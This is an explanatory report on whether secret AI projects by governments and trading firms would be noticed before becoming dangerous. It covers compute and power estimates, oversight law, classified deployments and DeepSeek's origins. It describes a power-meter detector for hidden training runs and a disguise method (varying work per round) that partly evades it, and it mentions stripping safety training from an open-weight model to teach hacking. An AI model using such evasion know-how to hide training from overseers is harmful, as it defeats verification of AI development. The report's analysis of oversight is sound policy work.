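# Would secret AI development by governments and financial firms be noticed before it becomes dangerous?

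## What would it mean to notice a secret AI project in time?

A secret AI project builds or runs an advanced AI system while hiding its existence, purpose or capability from the public or regulators. Most public knowledge of advanced AI comes from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have to tell customers what their systems can do to sell them. These companies also keep models to themselves for a while before release, but they eventually need buyers, while intelligence agencies and trading firms don't.

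The lack of a product is probably the main reason to single out governments and financial firms. Both can also pay for large computers, already employ mathematicians and engineers, and had habits of secrecy long before AI, such as security clearances and closely guarded trading strategies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technology usually spreads because a small group that has it gains more by selling or leasing it than by keeping it. His argument appears in a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a forum post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He allowed an exception for war, where a sale might strengthen the enemy. Trading and espionage look like exceptions too, because a fund that sells its method of predicting prices loses its advantage, and an agency that reveals how it breaks into foreign networks loses its access.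 A commenter on the same post raised both possibilities, a hedge fund secretly developing a self-improving system and a well-funded agency such as the US National Security Agency.

Christiano also argues that a small group, even with a technical lead, normally does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A secret project can reduce this disadvantage, but not eliminate it, by reading what everyone else publishes while publishing nothing itself.

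### Chips, FLOP and megawatts

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the long computation that sets those numbers by having the model make predictions about huge amounts of data and correcting it slightly after each error. Inference is running the finished model. Training and inference both need AI chips, processors made for this kind of arithmetic. Because sites use different chips, analysts often convert their computing capacity to H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

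An example ties these units together. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a slightly higher figure, about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip instead of 1. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training. If the operator gets 40% of that in practice (an assumption, though a reasonable one), the site performs

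10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

which comes to about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP per day.

Whether that is a lot depends on where the danger starts, and people who have thought hard about this differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for international agreements that would prohibit training above a fixed total. The strictest sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵, and the remaining two at 10²⁷. Under the assumption above, the 10 MW site would pass the lowest ceiling in three days, the next in a month, and the highest in about eight years. The site would therefore be an urgent concern under the strictest proposal and a minor one under the two loosest.

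### Existence, purpose and capability

An outsider can learn three separate things about a project: that it exists, what it is for, and what its system can do. Headlines about a "discovered" AI site usually don't distinguish between them. The company that supplies electricity to the 10 MW building, for example, may know that the building is there without knowing what it is for or what its system can do.

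The electricity supplier knows from the first bill that something in the building draws 10 MW day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a load doesn't show that the site is used for AI, since smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospital campuses also draw steady power. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

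A faster power meter could help an inspector detect synchronous training. In this kind of training, all the chips compute, exchange results, and start the next round together, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed varies. The researchers tested it on simulated power data for operators who claimed to be only running finished models. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that operators made no attempt to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

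They then tried eight ways of hiding, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per round succeeded. In its strongest form, this trick hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the trick also required 93 to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. These are good results, but the power data came from a simulation, and somebody has to know about the building before anyone can put a meter on it.

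The inspector has now learned something about purpose, namely that someone here is training a model while claiming not to. The meter gives almost no information about capability. Two runs of the same length on the same chips could produce a model for designing proteins and a model for breaking into computers. To find out which, someone has to test the model or see the results of others' tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, does this kind of work. A hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026) lists among CAISI's tasks unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and the testing of American and adversary systems. Such tests require access to the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model for free or buy access to a commercial one,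 but a model on an agency's isolated network can't be downloaded or bought.

Observers also have access to different information. The public has journalism, planning records and commercial satellite pictures, which mostly offer clues that a project exists. A domestic regulator can demand documents from a firm under its authority but usually not from an intelligence agency. Members of a legislature can question the agency's officials in closed session and vote on its budget, though they depend heavily on what those officials choose to tell them. A rival state has spies, intercepts and its own satellites, and may learn of a project's existence, purpose and capabilities without telling anyone. The project's own staff know from their first day that it exists and often know its purpose, but even they may not know what the system can do until they test it, and the law may forbid them to talk. The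 detection delay, meaning the time from the start of a project until an outsider learns of it, therefore depends on which outsider is meant.

The public cannot reliably tell even whether a secret project exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable systems of the day.) They think analysts could trace much of the remainder too, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. If each is equivalent to roughly one H100, these chips would fill a hundred buildings like the one above. Most of them probably sit in the ordinary data centres of companies too small to have attracted attention, but no outsider can show that all of them do.

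### The test of timeliness

Notice is timely only if the date of noticing plus the time needed to respond falls before the date of danger:

date of noticing + response time < date of danger.

A secret project is noticed in time if the warning time, the gap between noticing and danger, is longer than the response time. Suppose a trading firm starts a project in January 2027, a regulator learns of it in November, and the system becomes able to do serious harm in July 2028. The detection delay is ten months and the warning time is eight. If the regulator needs six months to get a court order, inspect the site and halt the work, it has two months to spare. If the firm's lawyers prolong the process to a year, the regulator is four months late.

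Detection gets more study than response. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and acknowledge that they leave open what should follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could speed up change so much that societies would have to respond to its problems far faster than their institutions are designed to. If so, noticing a secret project early may help less than it seems, because the response would still be slow.

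Response time also depends on what the observer has learned. A regulator who knows only that a site exists may spend months establishing its purpose before being able to justify any intervention. Evidence of capability would shorten that time, but it tends to arrive last. The observer must also be able to act. An engineer inside the project may be alarmed long before any outsider suspects anything, but under this test, the project counts as noticed only when she reaches someone with the power to stop it.

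In this report, a system is dangerous once it can do serious harm, even if no one has used it that way yet. One example is the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack, such as one on a power grid or payment network, with little human help. Another is the ability to help people with modest training make a biological weapon they could not have made alone. The example that matters most to Forethought is automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors.

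The same project could reach these abilities years apart, so a warning can be in time for one and too late for another. Some abilities also leave more opportunity to respond than others. An attack on computers needs little more than a network connection and could cause harm within hours. Someone trying to make a weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and practice, and the police have a chance to intervene at each of those points. Automated research injures nobody directly, but it could speed up the development of the other two abilities, so a warning that seemed early might turn out to have been late.

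### Bostrom on who would be watching

In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 84), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether national or international authorities would see an intelligence explosion coming, meaning a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems. He wrote that "intelligence agencies do not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects". He attributed this to the common view that superintelligence was nowhere near, and added in a note that agencies which were looking hard might not let it show. He expected the major agencies to start monitoring the relevant groups and individuals once prestigious scientists widely believed there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was close. A government could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress.

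He thought the difficulty of monitoring would depend on its goal. To keep track of the leading project, an agency might only have to watch the few projects with the most resources. To prevent all work outside authorised institutions, it would have to watch a great many small groups and lone researchers. He noted that capable people leave trails in published papers, conference talks, degrees and correspondence. But a project that was secret from the outset could pose as ordinary software development. Only skilled analysts reading its code could tell the difference, so an agency could check only a handful of suspects. Grace summarised his view as saying that very large projects might be easy to monitor, while small ones designed for secrecy might be hard to trace.

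Bostrom did not rule out a total intelligence failure. He also worried that leaders might ignore a correct warning, which is a problem of response time in the terms used above. He recalled how hard it was to start the American atomic bomb project. Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even after the project had reached its full scale.

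One premise in the passage is out of date. Bostrom wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer", and that some of the theory needed no more than pen and paper. He expected whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, to be easier to monitor because it would take a lot of physical equipment. Large AI training runs now take a lot of equipment too, and by his reasoning a project with ten thousand chips and 10 MW of power should also be easier to monitor.

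This may not last, though. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep lowering the computing needed for a given dangerous ability, and Scher and Thiergart note that newer chips perform the same number of FLOP with much less power. They also think it feasible, if not trivial, for a state to covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for a run spread across many modest sites. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, see the same trend towards smaller clusters, but argue that whistleblower programmes and custody records for chips could still be effective against it. How much of Bostrom's pessimism about small projects is still justified therefore depends largely on how small a site outsiders can find.

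Bostrom's forecast about the agencies has partly come true. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that various agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security, as researchers at the policy institute IAPS noted. On 4 October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the force as concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. The work reported so far doesn't amount to a search for hidden projects, but as Bostrom's own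 note implies, the lack of a public search is weak evidence that nobody is searching.

In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan quotes the passage and calls it politically naive, mainly for assuming that technology firms were not already tied to the national security apparatus. The objection is stronger when the secret project belongs to a government. Bostrom expects intelligence agencies to do the watching. If an agency is building the system itself, or is a firm's secret client, the people best equipped to notice already know and have strong reasons to keep quiet. Timely notice then depends on a legislature, a rival state or an employee.

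## What can a government build or run without the public knowing?

A government can get an advanced AI system for its own use in three ways. It can train a model itself. It can run a copy of a company's model on a classified network, where only people with security clearances can use it. Or it can take over or direct a company's project. The public record mostly shows governments running companies' models, which is also the option that leaves the least for outsiders to see.

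### Training a model inside an agency

An agency that trains its own model needs chips, electricity and people with the right expertise, just as a company does. Under the assumptions of the earlier example (H100s at 40% of peak speed, one kilowatt each), a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days takes about 2,900 chips and 3 MW, and would fit inside an existing building on a military base. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period takes about 290,000 chips and 290 MW. That site would probably need its own substation, and its chip order would be large enough to stand out to the supplier.

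An agency could hide a smaller project, such as the one that produced the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, which was close to the frontier in 2024. DeepSeek's technical report from that year says the company trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips, and it lists roughly 200 contributors. The training figures leave out earlier experiments, and the frontier has moved a long way since.

So far the US government has publicly announced its big computers. In October 2025 the Department of Energy said its Argonne National Laboratory would get Solstice, which will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If one Blackwell is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, Solstice could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. The department has also offered companies land for AI data centres at four of its sites, and in November 2025 President Trump ordered it to combine its computers and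 scientific data into one platform, under the name Genesis Mission.

Even when a machine is publicized, though, outsiders learn little about the work done on it. Some national laboratories keep separate computers for classified research and don't publish the list of jobs they run. An AI training run could be scheduled among the weapons simulations without changing the building or the load the electricity supplier sees.

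### Running a company's model on a classified network

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) lists eight companies in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover two levels of network, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Impact Level 6 handles secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. One level down, for sensitive but unclassified work, service members can use military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, as Fortune (2026) reported in September.

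Anyone could learn that the arrangement existed and roughly what it was for, because the Pentagon wanted them to. But Breaking Defense noted that the announcements left out when the models would be available and how much, if anything, the companies would be paid. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress and the public no details of the contracts beyond permission for "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms, the safeguards and the internal testing. Warren is a critic of the administration, but her complaint about missing details matches the trade press's reporting.

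She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which at the time of the letter had not released any AI model to the public. Outsiders therefore could not test a commercial version to make a fair guess about the classified one, as they can with OpenAI or Google.

An agency that runs somebody else's model needs to build very little. A copy for a small team might need only a few servers, in a room that already has power and guards. If the agency rents capacity in a commercial data centre, outsiders may not be able to identify it as a customer, even if they have studied the building closely. Epoch AI maps data centres from satellite pictures and permits, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that a perfect analysis of a site can leave analysts "in the dark about who uses it".

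Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks earlier, as part of a toolkit called Maven from the data company Palantir. Fortune (2026) reported in April that such hosting depended on a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud. The administration later tried to ban Anthropic from government work. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that was not yet available to the public, according to Breaking Defense. This use came out through the press, not an announcement, and the reports don't establish what the NSA used the model for.

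The Pentagon also wants to change the models it runs. Until now, a model on a classified network could be given secret documents but not trained on them. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, citing MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train copies of companies' models on classified data in a secure data centre. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified data. These reports don't show that the training has begun. But such extra training usually takes far less computing than the original run, so it would add little to a site's power use. It would also make tests of the public version a worse guide to how the classified copy behaves.

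### Taking over or directing a company

If the state takes over an existing project, the chips, power and researchers are already in place. An open takeover would be hard to miss, because a well-known company would stop publishing or cancel products, its engineers would apply for clearances, and customers and investors would want to know why. A quiet takeover is more worrying, because the company could keep selling its ordinary models while supplying its best one only to the government. To outsiders, it would look like the company was taking its time over a release.

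The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something close to the open form in its 2024 annual report. It called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multi-year contracts and the military's highest priority rating for their supplies, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Other customers would notice when their own deliveries slipped. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies like this one are steering AI policy off course. The analogy is misleading at least about secrecy, because the commission proposed a fairly conspicuous program rather than a hidden laboratory.

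Nothing public suggests that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is a secret AI development programme. It will not function as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express, and it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders adopted a charter on 15 October and commissioned a study of AI risks, but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who also promoted the classified-network agreements, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches and other problems. Clayton, who heads the force, is considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

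The government would learn more about companies from all of this, but the public and Congress would learn nothing about the government's own systems. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies that might run those systems. The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law.

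A company can make government pressure visible by resisting it. Anthropic wanted limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted those limits removed. The dispute went to court, where much of it became public. There would be no such court record if a company agreed to everything the government asked.

### What is known of Chinese projects

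Chinese state bodies have also trained large models openly. In 2021 the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented WuDao 2.0, a model it said had 1.75 trillion parameters. The Chinese military is less open, but some of its AI work still becomes public. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a published paper in which researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army described adapting Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have also learned a good deal from procurement notices, in which Chinese military units advertise for AI suppliers.

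A published paper can reveal a supercomputer that its owners left out of public rankings. China stopped entering its fastest supercomputers in the international Top500 ranking, but in 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in high-performance computing, for a calculation on a new Sunway machine. To win, the team had to publish how fast the machine ran, so foreign specialists learned that it existed and what it could do.

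But these examples are a biased sample, because they come from people who published or advertised. As of November 2026 there is no public evidence that China, the United States or any other state has secretly trained a frontier-scale model. There is good evidence of classified use of commercial models, and of plans to train copies of them further. Anything beyond that is speculation, though it is reasonable speculation, because a well-run secret project would leave the public record looking much as it does now. The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt that there are very large secret sites, which are harder to hide, than to doubt that there are a few thousand chips on a military base.

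### The data centre near Ypsilanti

Outsiders can partly see one American project, a computing centre that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico, plan to build near Ypsilanti, Michigan. The university's *U-Michigan announces most advanced AI research complex with historic Los Alamos alliance* (2025) put the cost at $1.25 billion, including $100 million from the state. It described two centres, an academic one and another for Los Alamos staff working on "critical national security AI challenges". Los Alamos would have 85% of the floor space, according to the university's Ford School (2026).

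The project's existence was never secret, and the partners would have struggled to hide it. The university's regents voted on one site in October 2024 and on a larger one in June 2025, after the first plan for a substation fell through, and a memo went to a state funding board. The building also needs water and sewer services. In April 2026 the local utility board proposed a 12-month halt to those services for new data centres, according to *Ypsilanti utility board halts University of Michigan nuclear weapons data center* (St. Clair, 2026), an article on the partisan World Socialist Web Site.

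The centre's purpose took longer to come out. The university promised in its FAQ that nobody would manufacture nuclear weapons there. That was true, but only a few specialised plants make weapons, and residents were asking about design research. 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter* reports that neither partner answered when a reporter asked whether data from the centre would serve nuclear-weapons science in any way. The city council had already voted to oppose the project, partly because of the weapons connection.

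The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center* (2026) reports that at a public open house in January 2026, the student newspaper asked Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory meant to support nuclear weapons research at the University of Michigan's proposed data center. "The short answer is yes," he said, 15 months after the regents first voted on the project. Anyone who had read the laboratory's budget should have expected this answer. The laboratory requested $5.79 billion for 2026 and earmarked 84% of that for nuclear weapons, according to 404 Media. The work includes simulated detonations and studies of how nuclear material ages, according to News From The States' *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*.

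A member of Congress got more information. In June 2026 the Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2026) sent the university a list of questions, and its president, Domenico Grasso (2026), answered 21 of them in a letter that the director of Los Alamos also signed. They wrote that the centre would draw about 50 MW at first and 100 MW after several years, and that they were still considering two sites. They also wrote that the laboratory's research there "could also address needs" for nuclear deterrence, which is weaker than Fitch's yes.

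At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 100 MW would support about 100,000 of them, enough for 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months if the operators used them for nothing else. The operators will almost certainly use them for other work too. Outsiders still don't know which machines will be installed, how much of the classified work will be AI rather than ordinary physics simulation, or what any model trained there will be able to do. Even the floor space is uncertain. 404 Media, citing the university's press release, reports a total of at most 240,000 square feet, while the University of Michigan's Ford School says 50,000 square feet is 15% of the total, which implies about 333,000.

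Most of this became public because the laboratory partnered with a public university and chose a site off its own grounds. According to Grasso's letter, Los Alamos is also expanding its computing facilities in New Mexico. That expansion needs no vote by Michigan regents, and federal land is generally exempt from local zoning. A project designed for secrecy would go to a place like that, so Ypsilanti is a better guide to how much the public can learn about carelessly placed projects than about secret ones.

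### Who is entitled to know

Some outsiders have a legal right to learn what the public can't. The strictest American form of secrecy is the special access programme, a classified programme with tighter limits on who may know about it than its classification level alone requires. The government admits that some of these programmes exist but denies or refuses to discuss others, which it calls unacknowledged.

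Under section 119 of title 10 of the US Code, the defence secretary must send the congressional defence committees a yearly report on special access programmes, with budgets, milestones and a short description of each new one. The Pentagon may not start a new programme until it has notified the committees and 30 days have passed. But the secretary can waive the ordinary report for a particular programme if reporting it that way would harm national security. The department then gives the information only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, about a dozen legislators at most. They can't discuss it with colleagues who lack access, and few of them are likely to know much about AI training runs.

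The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, with allowance for protecting sensitive sources and methods. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders for a covert action, which is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. Training a model wouldn't normally count as covert action, but using one to sabotage a foreign power grid might.

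Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can read classified files and interview staff, so they are probably better placed than legislators to find out what a system can do. But the CIA director can stop an inspector general's audit to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees. The defence secretary has a similar power over certain sensitive investigations. Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, has had less success overseeing the CIA. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024), a study of research inside secretive agencies, quotes a senior official of that office who said in 2001 that it had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

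Legislators can have a right to know about military AI and still lack good information. Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, one of the committees with the strongest claim to the facts, and she was still writing public letters to get contract terms. Her letter concerned programmes that the Pentagon had announced, but legislators can't ask about a project they have never heard of. The reporting rules for special access programmes also don't specifically require the results of tests for dangerous AI abilities.

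Members of the public can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its first exemption lets agencies withhold properly classified ones. Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, known as a Glomar response, if the answer would itself reveal a secret. The act doesn't cover private companies, so the public can't use it to request records directly from a company that supplied an agency's AI model.

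The newer rules on AI have the same gap. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, leaves national security to the member states and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. A system that also has civilian uses stays under the act for those uses, but an intelligence service that trains a model only for itself has no obligations to European regulators under the act.

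US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, such as processing benefit claims, but these are unlikely to reveal a secret project. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on federal AI leaves out intelligence agencies and AI inside national security systems, and it doesn't require the Pentagon to list individual uses. The inventories also record uses rather than training runs or computing sites.

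### Why an agency might hide research from its own managers

Joseph and Poznansky model the decisions of two people inside a government agency, a researcher and a manager. The researcher has an idea that might be very valuable but is controversial or likely to fail. The idea needs a pilot study, after which the manager decides whether to develop it. If the pilot goes wrong or shocks people, both the researcher and the manager risk what Joseph and Poznansky call political costs, such as an investigation or a ruined career.

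In an open agency, the manager refuses the pilot because he would know about it from the start and take much of the blame if it failed. The researcher can run the pilot without telling him if the agency is secretive. She takes more of the blame herself if it fails, and she goes to him only once she has evidence that the idea works.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose success would be worth 100 to each of them and has a 15% chance, so the pilot is worth 15 to each on average. Suppose also that the blame it attracts amounts to 20 in total. In the open agency, the manager bears 18 of that and the researcher 2. The manager would lose 3 on average, so there is no pilot. If the researcher works in secret, she bears 13 and he bears 7, because people partly forgive a boss who didn't know. She then gains 2 on average and he gains 8.

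This leads to two results that theories of managers and subordinates don't usually predict. The researcher hides the work even though she and the manager want the same thing, and the manager doesn't check on her even if checking is free and perfectly accurate. If he looked, he would be responsible, his share of the blame would go back up to 18, and he would have to stop a project he hopes will succeed. Joseph and Poznansky call this a don't-ask-don't-tell dynamic. As an example of the forgiveness it relies on, they cite President Reagan, who avoided some of the worst consequences of the Iran-Contra affair by saying that subordinates had acted without his knowledge.

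They illustrate the model with two CIA programmes of the early Cold War, MKULTRA, which tried to master mind control, and CORONA, which produced a reconnaissance satellite. They argue that such programmes might have been shelved without internal secrecy. Two cases picked because they suit the argument can't show how common the mechanism is, and nobody has a list of the secret pilot projects that never led to full programmes. But the supporting conditions do exist. Some agencies have unvouchered funds, which they can spend on research without explaining the purpose, and federal purchasing rules let agencies skip open competition when it would reveal a sensitive need.

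Whether a manager could plausibly be unaware of an AI pilot depends a lot on what it costs. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had cost about $18 billion at 691 MW, or roughly $26 million per megawatt, according to Epoch AI figures reported by 404 Media. At that rate, a 3 MW site costs about $80 million and a 290 MW site about $7.5 billion, which is about a tenth of the US government's published total for its National Intelligence Program in 2024 ($76.5 billion). A researcher might conceivably find a few million dollars without her manager asking questions, but somebody has to approve the land, power and chips for a $7.5 billion project, so it is not believable that her manager would be unaware of it.

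So the model fits work on an existing system much better than training a frontier system from scratch. A small team could take an open-weight AI model, remove its safety training, teach it to break into networks, and test how far it gets. The model predicts secrecy for a project like this because it needs modest computing and could attract plenty of blame. An ordinary military chatbot attracts no blame. The Pentagon publicly says that 1.3 million of its personnel have used its AI platform, and a manager there is more likely to be criticized for having no AI project than for having one.

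Large projects could still have a similar problem higher up. Joseph and Poznansky say their basic predictions hold with more layers of management, as long as secrecy divides insiders from outsiders at some level. An agency's director might know everything about a 290 MW site while the president or most legislators knew only its line in the budget, and some of those outsiders might prefer not to know more.

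### Do agencies lag behind companies?

Many people doubt that a government could secretly reach the frontier, because agencies have more trouble than companies hiring the researchers they would need. Most US civil servants on the ordinary pay scale can't earn much more than $195,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers millions. Los Alamos and most other national laboratories partly avoid the government pay limits because contractors run them, but they don't match company offers either. Clearance requirements also rule out many foreign researchers, and people who want to publish or found a company have little reason to join a classified project.

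In October 2025, the Energy Department's showpiece was Solstice, a system planned to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that around that time, Elon Musk's xAI already had 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, from the same Blackwell generation, running at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. An agency that wanted more chips would have to buy them from the same suppliers as everyone else or seize machines from a company.

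The Pentagon's own behaviour is perhaps the best evidence that it has no secret model as good as the commercial ones. Defending the May agreements, Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", which would be an unlikely worry if the department had such a model. The NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that the agency has no equally good model for hacking, a field in which it might have been expected to lead. Neither example proves that no better system exists, since an agency can buy commercial tools as well as build its own, and officials who work on one project may not know of another.

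I find this a fairly strong argument against a secret government model that is far ahead of the companies.

It is much weaker against a government that uses the companies' models. An agency with a copy of the best commercial model doesn't need to match the companies' salaries or chip orders. If the company hands the model over before releasing it, the agency has a better model than the public does without having trained one.

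## What can a trading firm or hedge fund build without regulators knowing?

A hedge fund has already built a model close to the frontier. High-Flyer, a Chinese fund that uses computer models to choose its trades, founded and funded DeepSeek, the company that made the V3 model. This is the only clear precedent. DeepSeek surprised most of the world in January 2025, although High-Flyer had been publishing details of its computers for years.

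### From High-Flyer's first cluster to DeepSeek

High-Flyer was buying AI chips long before ChatGPT made them scarce. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his first public interview in more than a decade to Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, and said he had about 100 graphics cards in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The main steps after that were:

- 2020: High-Flyer started up its first large cluster, with 1,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at a cost of 200 million yuan.
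- 2021: It completed a second cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, with about 10,000 A100s, for 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million).
- 2022: Its researchers explained at an Nvidia conference how they got the most out of the second cluster. In September the United States banned exports of the A100 to China, but High-Flyer already had its chips.
- April and May 2023: High-Flyer announced on 11 April that it would build large AI models, and in May it named the new company DeepSeek.
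- November 2023: DeepSeek released its first general language model, which anyone could download.
- May 2024: DeepSeek released V2 at a very low price and set off a price war among Chinese AI companies.
- August 2024: An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, described the design of Fire-Flyer 2, down to the number of network switches.
- December 2024 and January 2025: DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, a phone app on 15 January, and R1, a model trained to reason step by step, on 20 January.
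- 27 January 2025: Nvidia lost almost a fifth of its market value in one day.

The clusters' existence was never secret. High-Flyer posted the size and cost of both on its website and on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, according to Baptista's *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*.

The purpose was harder to see. High-Flyer's *Empowered, Inspired and Enabled by AI* says researchers were using 96% of Fire-Flyer 2 in February 2022, more than a year before the announcement, but not what they were using it for. Outsiders mostly assumed they were predicting prices. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* still describes the machines as a way "to analyze financial data". Liang told Yu that for pure quantitative investing "just a few cards would be enough", and that he had bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about the limits of AI. He said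 this after founding DeepSeek, when he had reason to say he'd had the idea early, so his account may oversimplify what happened. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) similarly says the effort began as a hobby.

Different groups noticed the project at different times. Chinese business journalists knew by May 2023 that High-Flyer had 10,000 chips and wanted to build human-level AI. Western specialists noticed about a year later. In a second interview, in July 2024, Yu cited praise for V2 from the research firm SemiAnalysis and from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Financial Times had profiled the fund the month before, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch" before the January 2025 panic. Investors noticed last, nearly four years after High-Flyer built the second cluster and a month after anyone could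 download V3. Liu (2025), in *What Is the DeepSeek Effect?*, writes that few people had expected this kind of innovation to come from a quantitative fund.

Most of the world overlooked DeepSeek, even though High-Flyer hardly hid it. High-Flyer gave off every sign in the list voluntarily, and it gave talks and published papers partly because Liang thinks openness attracts good researchers. A fund that preferred secrecy could have done none of this, and then only Nvidia, the builders and the staff would have known much. High-Flyer is therefore good evidence that a fund can assemble the chips and the people, but it is little help in estimating how quickly outsiders would find a fund that kept quiet.

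Despite all this publicity, outsiders don't know how many chips DeepSeek has. It has acknowledged using Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips for its V2 and V3 models. Baptista notes that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed without evidence that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100s.

Each A100 in Fire-Flyer 2 performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a little under a third of what an H100 can do, so the cluster is equivalent to about 3,200 H100s. A server with eight chips draws 2,500 watts, according to An and colleagues. The roughly 1,250 servers would then draw about 3 MW, not counting cooling and storage, the same as the small site on a military base in the earlier example.

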